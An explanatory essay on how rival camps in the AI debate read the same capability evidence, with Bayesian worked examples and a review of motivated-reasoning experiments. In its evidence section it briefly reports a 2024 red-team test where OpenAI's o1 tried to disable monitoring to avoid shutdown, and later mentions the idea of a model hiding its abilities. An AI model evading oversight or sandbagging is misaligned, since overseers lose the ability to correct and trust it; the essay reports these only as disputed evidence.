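# How opposing camps read the same evidence about AI capabilities

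## The camps, the evidence and the psychology in brief

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely often draw opposite conclusions from the same test result. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its best-known graph, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had "broken" the graph, because METR could no longer measure the limit of the model's abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, told readers of the same graph to take a deep breath.

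Both men had the same data, but their interpretations depended on what they already believed, what they took the graph to measure, and perhaps what they wanted to be true. People have similar disputes over most capability evidence, meaning any result offered to show what an AI system can or cannot do. They tend to fall into camps, groups that share a public position on AI, and these camps are easy to misdescribe.

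### Newton's two camps and Riley's nine

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in a much-quoted Platformer article, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended a conference in Berkeley, where he was struck by how much people who criticise AI from outside differ from the worried people who build or study it. The outsiders, by his account, hold that AI "is fake and sucks": language models only predict text, making them bigger brings shrinking returns, and Silicon Valley will probably never earn its money back. The insiders hold that AI is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the insiders, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time, the sums technology companies were spending, and a file he keeps of surprising uses, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He argued that the first camp was focusing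 on what AI does badly while engineers were extending the most it can do.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and calls himself an AI sceptic, answered the following week. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted the sceptics into nine groups and asked whether eight of them think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the group he called neo-Luddites, journalists such as Ed Zitron. Among the seven, the cognitive scientists mostly doubt that larger language models alone will reach human-level intelligence, and many of them expect other methods to get there. The education sceptics worry because the tools work well enough to tempt students to avoid thinking. The ninth group was Marcus alone, who in Riley's view fits several of the others. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), whom Riley had listed as a technical sceptic, thought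 the description of that group sounded right.

Riley was not neutral, since he is a friend of Marcus and wrote as a member of what he called a movement. His objection still mostly holds, and Newton had half conceded it in advance by writing that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". The objection also matters for judging how people react to evidence. A model that reasons much better than its predecessor contradicts something that Riley's cognitive scientists believe, but nothing that his sceptics of AI art and literature believe about human expression. An observer who lumps the two groups together will mistake the art sceptics' indifference to a new result for denial. Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, took Newton to be saying that the first camp is immune to evidence. Karpf's own position, that AI is real and the hype manufactured,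 fits neither of Newton's camps.

Newton also covered only critics. He said he heard nobody at the conference argue for speeding AI up, so his account leaves out the enthusiasts.

### Four camps by what they expect

Sorting people by what they expect AI to do gives four camps.

The first camp thinks AI is overhyped. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus returned to a warning he first gave in August 2023, that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) might turn out to be a financial dud. He argued that prices have fallen, competition has grown and profits remain elusive, while one recent family of models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. In his view, reliability may be improving, but perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions invested. His case is largely about money, so a high test score does little to strengthen or weaken it. The computer scientist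 Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender dispute the capability claims themselves. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they argued that the hacking incidents AI companies announced that summer came down to poor security, and that the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked. The second argument has looked weaker since November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof doesn't affect their complaint that talk of "runaway models" lets companies shift responsibility onto their products.

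The second camp thinks AI is powerful and beneficial. President Trump stated this view plainly at the White House in late September 2026, standing beside the heads of several AI companies. He called AI "a very positive thing" that could turn out substantially bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to the transcript in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of the hostile podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, includes other examples. OpenAI's Sam Altman proclaimed that we have already entered the Singularity, the point at which machine-driven progress runs away from human control or prediction, and Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg wrote long posts on "superhuman AI".

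The third camp also expects AI to become very powerful, but fears that people may lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, possibly to the point of extinction. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused some 80% of the speed-up. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project took this as a reason to move their predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Before METR's estimate, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

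Much of the second camp and much of the third, then, share a view of capabilities. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls it the "superintelligence perspective". On this view, AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems better than any human at nearly every mental task, and the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. People can accept all three claims and still disagree about whether the change will be welcome. Some people belong to both camps. Altman, for example, spoke at the UN Security Council in September 2026, at a meeting where AI company heads briefed ambassadors on the risks.

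The fourth camp sees AI as a normal technology that spreads slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in a 2025 essay, which the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised as likening AI to electricity. Readers often took them to be predicting that progress would stall, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Before a better model can change the economy, they argue, developers must turn it into a usable product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. In their view, a more capable model does not remove the later obstacles. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

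When interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they told the new converts that they had misunderstood it. In their view, sympathy for the thesis should not rise with a weak model or fall with a breakthrough. The evidence they would count against it is about how AI is used. They are building a system to detect when AI agents cross the thresholds for large real-world effects, and they accept that crossing those thresholds would put their claims about obstacles under much more strain.

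Williams's own position, "responsible AI scepticism", is similar. He accepts that capabilities are rising fast but doubts that change will be as fast or as large as the superintelligence perspective predicts. He counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, and Riley listed both Narayanan and Kapoor as sceptics of AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, tell readers not to take them for AI sceptics.

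### What each camp has at stake

The enthusiasts' financial interest is the easiest to see. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently held a blockbuster stock market flotation when METR published its November 2026 figures. Shareholders in such a company gain from any result that makes its models look strong. Gebru sees a financial motive in the warnings about AI too. In the interview with Goodman, she argued that company heads who describe their systems as superintelligent are marketing them, and that they are lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. That may be true of some executives, but it explains less about people who issue the same warnings and sell no AI.

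Those people have stakes of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears catastrophe from AI, writes in his weekly newsletter (*AI #196*, 2026) that he is thankful others now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. The AI Futures Project has staked its reputation on forecasts with specific dates, and would lose some of it if 2027 passed uneventfully.

Sceptics also gain from the argument, though less. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, asks listeners for support on the ground that venture capitalists do not fund critical analysis of the industry. Presumably some of those listeners would leave if the host adopted the industry's view. Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for work on the harms and hype of AI. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, complained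 that Newton had passed over his six books and his Senate testimony and had avoided crediting him for seeing important things early. Someone who wants credit for early warnings has a reason to hope that they come true. But according to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, some sceptics have suffered severe career consequences for pushing back on hype, which would be a reason to keep quiet or change sides.

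Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, which gives them more to lose by admitting it.

Group standing is harder to measure than money, but it shows in how people write. Disconnect treats "Luddite" as "a badge of honor". Riley closes by praising "our movement", and Mowshowitz thanks those rallying "to fight the good fight". People who write like this belong to a group and would lose standing if they left it. Everyone in this argument has some interest at stake, which is a reason to check their reasoning but doesn't show that any of them has misread the evidence.

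"Partisan" can mean loyal to a camp or loyal to a political party, and the two loyalties need not coincide. Trump praised the industry with Anthropic's Dario Amodei beside him, though Amodei's company publishes warnings about its own technology. Newton and Marcus disagree about nearly everything in Newton's essay, but both want a dedicated AI regulator. Views on AI may still become more divided by party. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that links people's beliefs about AI's economic effects to existing political divides in North America and suggests that politicians could easily exploit them.

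### The evidence they argue over

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Developers usually announce a new model with charts of its benchmark scores beside those of its predecessors.

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the score partly reflects memory. Newton and Marcus had a small dispute about this. GPT-4 correctly answered trick prompts that Marcus had used to expose flaws in earlier models, and Newton took that as progress. Marcus replied that newer models often train on the examples he had published and still "miss slight variations". Either explanation could account for the correct answers to the old prompts, so only testing with new variations can show which is right.

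A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it by timing people on a large set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. A main contributor to the original research, writing for METR (2026), warned that many readers overstate the figure's precision and mistake its meaning. A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and the model may finish them much faster.

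Horizons on certain software tasks have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks for METR's November 2026 update. The rest of their title is about how those capabilities are getting harder to measure, so each camp can quote part of it. The models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A day after the update, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's graph greatly overstate what AI does in real work inside OpenAI and Google.

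In a red-team test, testers deliberately try to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour in a model. In one from 2024, testers led OpenAI's model o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. A reader can focus on the attempt or on the contrived set-up. Newton considered both, and concluded that the result was probably no reason to panic but should give people some pause.

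### Motivated reasoning and identity-protective cognition

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the idea its classic statement in a 1990 article, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with directional goals can believe what they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral onlooker. They search their memories for facts that support the answer and favour the rules of inference that lead to it, and they feel objective because they have built a real case.

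This makes the bias hard to catch in any single argument. A reader who hopes that METR's graph is wrong can find sound objections to it, since METR's own author supplies several, but the same reader might not have looked for them if the line had been flat. A same-standard check means asking whether one would have accepted the method if the result had gone the other way. It applies equally to a worried forecaster who welcomes a steep line without reading the appendix.

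Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group that shares a belief. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his colleagues developed the idea in a 2007 paper on why white men in the United States rate many dangers lower than other people do. They traced the gap largely to white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who had roles that gave them status and would be threatened if activities such as gun ownership were called dangerous. Kahan later applied the idea to climate change and then ran experiments on how political groups read data. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but people can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. Bending the evidence to fit the group's view therefore benefits the individual, even if it harms the public.

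Much of that carries over to AI. A schoolteacher's or an accountant's opinion about whether superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 won't affect whether they do, but colleagues and followers react to it immediately. Legislators drafting a safety law and researchers choosing what to work on for five years also have a group to please, but they face consequences if they are wrong.

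## When the same evidence should lead people to different conclusions

Two people can read the same test result honestly and still end up further apart than they began. Bayes' rule, the usual standard for how beliefs should change, shows how this can happen. It is a theorem of probability theory that gives the belief a person should hold after seeing new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. For example, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

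odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds before the evidence express the person's prior, the probability they initially gave the claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The probability of the claim equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

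Readers have to supply the prior and both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. For most capability evidence, nobody knows the right values, so honest people can choose different ones.

### One high score, two readers

Suppose a developer announces that its model got a high score on a benchmark, and two readers are judging whether the model has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The score might also be high because the test leaked into the training data. The readers agree that the chance of a high score is 0.9 if the model has the skill or the test leaked, and 0.05 otherwise. They also agree that a leak is equally likely whether or not the model has the skill.

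Reader A starts with a prior of 0.7 and a 10% suspicion of leakage, while Reader B starts with a prior of 0.2 and an 80% suspicion. If the model lacks the skill, A puts the chance of a high score at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and B puts it at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that the model has the skill | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a high score if it has the skill | 0.90 | 0.90 |
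| Chance of a high score if it lacks the skill | 0.135 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Belief after the high score | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The gap between them grows from 0.50 to 0.70, even though neither has made an error. The calculations don't depend on what either of them wants.

Most of the gap comes from their different suspicions of leakage. If B shared A's 10% suspicion, the score would raise B's probability to about 0.63 and the gap would shrink to 0.31. Starting from 80%, B learns more about the test than about the model. The high score should raise B's suspicion of a leak from 80% to 94%, while A's rises only from 10% to 13%. Given B's starting beliefs, Bayes' rule requires B to trust the test less after the unwelcome result, even though this looks like bad faith to an onlooker.

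A second test, on questions that could not have leaked, would settle most of the dispute. A high score on it would have a likelihood ratio of 18 for both readers, raising A's probability above 0.99 and B's to about 0.85. Benchmarks do leak, so B's worry is reasonable, but a figure as high as 80% would need support in any particular case.

### When people should move in opposite directions

A and B moved apart, but they both moved up. Belief polarization in the strict sense requires that two people start on opposite sides and each become surer of their own side. Psychologists long treated this as simply irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when it is irrational and when it isn't.

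If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each possibility, they have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction, however far apart their priors are. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about a third factor that affects the evidence other than through the claim itself. Jern and his co-authors give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

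Leakage as described above can't move two readers in opposite directions, because a leak only makes a high score less informative. Even a reader who was certain of a leak would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and wouldn't change their estimate. The third factor has to be able to make a high score count as evidence against skill. Suppose an unscrupulous developer trains on the test only when its model would otherwise fail. A skilled model gets a near-perfect score 30% of the time. An unskilled one gets it 2% of the time if the developer is honest and 80% of the time if the developer is unscrupulous. If A puts the chance that this developer is unscrupulous at 10% and B puts it at 80%, then after a near-perfect score, A's probability that the model is skilled should rise from 0.70 to 0.88. B's should fall from 0.20 to 0.10 because, given B's view of the developer, an unskilled model is more likely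 than a skilled one to get that score.

Jern and colleagues used the same idea to reanalyze the best-known experiment on the subject. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and both groups came away more convinced of what they already thought. Jern and colleagues assume that participants expected researchers to lean towards the expert consensus, and thought their own view was out of step with it. A supporter could then attribute the opposing study to researcher bias and accept the favorable one. With the numbers they chose, a supporter who gave a 0.80 probability that the death penalty deters crime should rise to about 0.88, and an opponent who gave 0.20 should fall to about 0.12. They don't claim that participants reasoned this way, only that the data cannot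 rule it out.

They also checked whether such cases are rare. When they drew the probabilities at random for situations with a suitable third factor, two Bayesian reasoners diverged in roughly 5 to 12% of trials. They then gave 417 online participants a chart showing how common each of four diseases was, followed by two contradictory test results, one pointing to a common disease and one to a rare disease of a different class. The right response was to discount the rare result and become surer of the original diagnosis. When the researchers asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer, against 22% in a control group whose results gave no reason to prefer either test. When they didn't ask, the most common response was to become less sure, which was a mistake. So people respond to the logic of the situation, but unevenly, and a fair number polarize when they shouldn't or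 fail to polarize when they should.

The same evidence can also polarize people on several questions. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) considers two people who differ on both economic policy and immigration. One gives the liberal answer a 62.5% chance of being right on each question, and the other gives it 37.5%. They then learn only that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. With the priors in Danenberg's example, the first person rises to 75% on each question and the second falls to 25%. The camps in the AI debate also differ on several related questions. A finding that very capable models always bring rapid economic change, with no evidence about how capable models will become, could push enthusiasts and sceptics apart on both capability and economics without either side misreading it.

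### Why experiments struggle to tell a motive from a prior

If honest readers can diverge this much, divergence alone is poor evidence of motivated reasoning. Many experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning have the same weakness, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. They criticise two standard designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same method to everyone but tell some participants that it reached a conclusion their party likes and others that it reached one their party dislikes. In "party cues", researchers keep the information the same and change which party endorses it. If ratings follow the party, researchers usually infer that party loyalty biased people's reasoning.

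Switching the conclusion, however, changes both how welcome it is and how surprising it is, and surprising results deserve more scrutiny. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers, illustrates this with an experiment by Dan Kahan, who asked Americans to judge a short reasoning test. He told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it and told others that climate sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. But someone who already thinks climate sceptics reason badly would have a reason to doubt a test that ranks sceptics higher, even without caring about any party.

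One way to test for bias is to measure people's priors and fix the likelihood ratio. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, then showed them the word TRUE or FALSE, after explaining that this signal was right two times in three. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so someone who was at 50% should go to 67% on seeing TRUE. Any bias towards one's own party shows up as a departure from the Bayesian answer. In this study and a follow-up, people who scored better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to that answer, and the researchers found little sign that they were more biased, as Kahan's line of work had suggested they would be. The design is unrealistic, though, because nobody announces an AI model with a one-word signal of known accuracy.

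Motives can still affect how people read evidence. *The Heart Trumps the Head* separated hope from expectation by asking people who they wanted to win a US presidential election and who they thought would win. Among 811 participants, it found larger shifts towards polling evidence when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, though the effect was modest. Hope and expectation also differ in the AI debate. People who fear catastrophe expect powerful AI and mostly dread it, so wishful thinking would make them doubt the evidence of rapid progress. If something biases them towards accepting it, concern for their reputation or their place in a group is a more likely cause.

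*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) gives the clearest account of what it would take to show that people are engaged in motivated reasoning. It starts from Kunda's distinction between accuracy motives, where people want to reach the correct conclusion, and directional motives, where they want to reach a particular one. People with a directional motive can look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, give that evidence more weight, or think up counterarguments to the rest. But people who are trying to be accurate can do the same things. A sceptic who reads only sceptical newsletters may be avoiding bad news, or may think those writers are the most reliable. Someone who believes the opposite of what an AI executive says may be stubborn, or may have noticed that the executive was talking to investors.

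Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. They reviewed the research on climate change and concluded that most of the evidence fits both accounts, and so doesn't establish how common directional reasoning is. The difference matters in practice because a person with an accuracy motive will respond to evidence that meets their standards, while a person with a directional motive may need a different reason to listen.

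Their test is too strict in requiring someone who aims at accuracy to judge new information independently of the belief it bears on. Reader B fails that test because B suspects a leak behind the high score partly due to a low opinion of the model. *Reasoning about climate change* argues, more defensibly, that when a source may be unreliable, it can be rational to doubt the source before giving up much of what one knows. On that view, a link between group identity and judgments of evidence shows nothing about motive if it disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs.

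### When the distrust is itself motivated

B's 80% suspicion of a leak still needs an explanation. Suppose B has no particular evidence of a leak and settled on 80% because a skilled model would embarrass B in front of colleagues. The inputs to B's calculation are then biased, but every later step is still correct, so B counts as rational in a Bayesian analysis that takes the inputs as given.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) reports an experiment designed so that priors could not explain the result. People trusted messages that suited their party about 9 percentage points more than messages that didn't. But Druckman and McGrath are right that rejecting a source doesn't by itself reveal a motive, because people sincerely disagree about whom to trust. A reader may distrust an AI company because it has shares to sell, which is a sound reason for some distrust. Whether it justifies 80%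 distrust depends on the company's record, which people can argue about without guessing at anyone's motives.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) studied how wanting an outcome affects the choice between explanations. Participants saw a coloured ball drawn from one of two urns, X or Y, and estimated the probability that it came from X. The urns came in two versions with different mixes of colours, and participants didn't know which version was in use, so the same ball could count for or against X. In some rounds, participants earned more if the urn was X. More than 60% of them behaved like Bayesians, averaging over both versions, and the extra money moved their beliefs by about half a percentage point. It moved beliefs by 8.4 percentage points among the roughly 17% who picked the version that best fitted the ball and reasoned as if it were certain.

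The benchmark example shows why picking one explanation is risky. If B decides that the test leaked, B stays at 0.20, but if B decides that it was clean, B jumps to 0.82. A slight reason to favor one explanation can therefore change B's conclusion drastically, while it would have much less effect on someone who weighs both.

For a Bayesian, the order in which information arrives makes no difference to the final belief. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this to test for motivated reasoning about real American ballot propositions. They told some participants which party's figures backed a proposition before showing the arguments, and told others afterwards. If loyalty distorts how people read arguments, the endorsement should have more effect when it comes first, but it did not. In a second study, they assigned people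 to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information still moved towards it, and the two sides differed by about 7% in how likely they were to say they would vote for the proposition. Among those who knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%.

Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that having to argue a case may bias people more than party loyalty does. If the same is true in AI disputes, the people most at risk of bias are those in every camp who write the newsletters, give the testimony and defend the forecasts, and their readers may be less biased.

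### The same-standard check

The same-standard check, in which a reader imagines the opposite result, has a basis in Bayes' rule. Before seeing a result, a Bayesian can't expect it to raise or lower their belief on average, because that expectation should already have changed the belief. This is called the martingale property, and Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people whose beliefs shift predictably violate it. Jern and colleagues describe the extreme case of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no set of priors can justify.

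People in every camp can read both high and low scores as support for their view. A sceptic may take a high score as a sign that test questions leaked into the training data and a low score as a sign of weakness. An enthusiast can read a high score as progress and a low one as proof that the test is out of date. Someone worried about catastrophe can read a high score as danger and a low one as a sign that the model is hiding what it can do. Any of these readings may be right in a given case, but someone who finds that every result has strengthened their view should suspect that they are no longer learning from results. Narayanan and Kapoor applied a check of this kind to their own side when they corrected people who had joined it after GPT-5.

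The crude form of the check requires equal reactions to good and bad results, which would fault honest people. A low score would lower B's probability from 0.20 to about 0.08, a shift more than three times as large as the rise after the high score. Leaks only inflate scores, so someone who suspects a leak should find a low score more telling. B's two possible shifts still balance when weighted by their likelihood, because B thought a high score much more likely, at about 76%. A fairer check is whether the reason behind an objection would also apply to the opposite result. "The test leaked" applies mainly to high scores, but "the test has too few questions" applies to both, so a reader who raises the second objection only against unwelcome scores should explain why.

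Readers who apply the check to themselves may find an assumption they had never stated, such as a figure for leakage, or an objection they would have accepted without scrutiny. The check works best before the result is out, when readers can write down how each outcome would affect their belief.

This test proves much less when used on somebody else. It is outcome switching with a single participant, so it has the confound that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand described, and nobody can rerun the announcement with the opposite score. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that analyse data. Because a Bayesian with a strong prior and a motivated reasoner can give the same answer, it recommends examining the intermediate steps of the analysis, but outsiders rarely see those steps when the reasoner is a public commentator.

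What people say about evidence can also be a poor guide to how much it changed their beliefs. In a 1987 study, Kunda showed participants research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than others did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Similarly, a commentator who criticises a benchmark in print may have privately shifted their view towards its result.

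If Gary Marcus accepted a flat line on METR's graph after objecting to a steep one, or Peter Wildeford accepted a steep line after objecting to a flat one, it would be fair to ask which objection no longer applied and whether he had held it before the graph came out. A poor answer would be a good reason to give his reading of the graph less weight. It would not show whether he had been protecting his standing, trusting the wrong people or just starting from a different prior.

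## Experiments on how political groups read the same data

Most of what psychologists know about biased reading comes from political questions, where large groups hold well-known and opposite views. The model for later experiments was the 1979 death-penalty study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Jern and colleagues reanalyzed. The researchers recruited 48 students at Stanford University, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Some students read that the before-and-after study found a deterrent effect and the comparison of neighbours found none, while the rest read about the same studies with the results swapped.

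Students rated the study that agreed with them more highly. Supporters of the death penalty tended to consider the comparison of neighbouring states convincing if it found deterrence and badly flawed if it didn't, and opponents did the reverse. After reading both studies, each side said it had become more certain of its view.

That last result is weaker than its fame suggests. Lord and his colleagues asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring those views before and after. A student who has just picked apart an unwelcome study may well report feeling surer even if their view hasn't changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, the students' own reports showed polarization, but a direct comparison of their ratings did not. The original experiment also gave every student one study on each side and had no control group, so it couldn't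 show how reading only an opposing study affects someone.

### Kahan's two-by-two table

Lord's students were judging the quality of a study, which is partly a matter of opinion. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave people a problem with a right answer. They tested two explanations for why the public stays divided over questions that evidence could settle. One is that people lack the skill to understand the evidence, in which case the most skilled should disagree least. The other, implied by the theory of identity-protective cognition, is that people use their skill to defend their group's position, so the most skilled might disagree most.

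In one version of the problem, participants read that researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes, with these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses the same figures to explain that the right method is to compare proportions. Of those who used the cream, 223 out of 298 (75%) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who didn't, so people who used the cream were less likely to get better. Comparing only the counts can suggest that the cream works, because the 223 users who got better outnumber both the 75 users who got worse and the 107 non-users who got better.

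In another version the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers showed the cream working. Two more versions replaced the patients with cities, the cream with a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the rashes with crime. In one, the numbers showed that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, and in the other that it was more likely to fall. The researchers expected the first result to fit the views of conservative Republicans and the second to fit those of liberal Democrats.

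A total of 1,111 American adults took part through the polling firm YouGov in the spring of 2013, each seeing one version of the problem. They also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Overall, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Even among people who got at least seven numeracy questions right, roughly the top tenth, 75% solved the skin-cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem.

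Politics had no meaningful effect on how people read the skin-cream tables but a large effect on how they read the tables about guns. Partisans who had answered three numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among those who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points (±14).

The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. When the table showed that the ban had raised crime, a highly numerate conservative was 21 percentage points more likely to see this than a less numerate one. When it showed that the ban had cut crime, the advantage was only 3 points. For liberals, the advantage was 32 points when the ban cut crime and 11 when it raised it. Kahan and his colleagues inferred that highly numerate people did the division only when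 they disliked the quick, wrong answer. The researchers could rule out the simpler explanation that people gave their party's answer without looking at the table, because then less numerate people would have been right as often as highly numerate ones when the right answer suited their party.

One reason for caution is that participants of average politics and numeracy were about 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the ban raising crime than when it showed the ban cutting crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail. If so, an expectation unrelated to party loyalty changed people's answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

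The famous finding is also imprecise. The estimated difference between the two partisan gaps was 20 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 36. A tenth of the sample was in the most numerate group and half of the sample saw gun data, so about 55 highly numerate people saw one of the two gun tables. The estimate for them depends heavily on a statistical model fitted to everyone else.

People often cite the study as evidence that political groups misread data that conflicts with their views, and that skill with numbers makes the misreading worse. Either claim could be true without the other, and later research has supported one much more than the other.

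### What happened when others repeated it

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted the earlier attempts to reproduce Kahan's finding on the effect of skill. One independent team had succeeded, with Australians, six had failed, and three had found mixed results. They listed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson, Andersson and colleagues, among the mixed results. Preregistration means that researchers publish their method and planned analysis before they collect data, which stops them from choosing an analysis afterwards because it gives a striking result. Other researchers describe the Persson study as a large study that failed to reproduce the effect.

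Kahan replied that some of the studies that failed to replicate his result had too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect. *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces his 2017 emails with Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman, whose study had just 55 participants, according to a commenter. Kahan objected that the participants also varied too little in politics and numeracy to test his result, and asked Ballarini and Sloman to withdraw the phrase "failed to replicate". Sloman admitted that they could have used more people and more conservatives, but answered that each person had done more tasks and that the results were systematic rather than random.

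Kahan was right about that study. The effect he had reported is a difference between two differences, so testing it requires plenty of people on both political sides and at both ends of the numeracy scale. Giving the same few people more tasks can't make up for having too few conservatives. But the same standard applies to Kahan's original study, where the margin of error was nearly as large as the effect.

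Stagnaro and his colleagues tried to answer the objection. They recruited 2,355 people, more than twice Kahan's number, from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors confirmed that the panel was representative enough. They kept the numbers in Kahan's table but spread participants across five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

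People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of Kahan's original study, the pattern was reversed. The partisan gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance. Only the tax question gave results resembling Kahan's, and those could also be due to chance.

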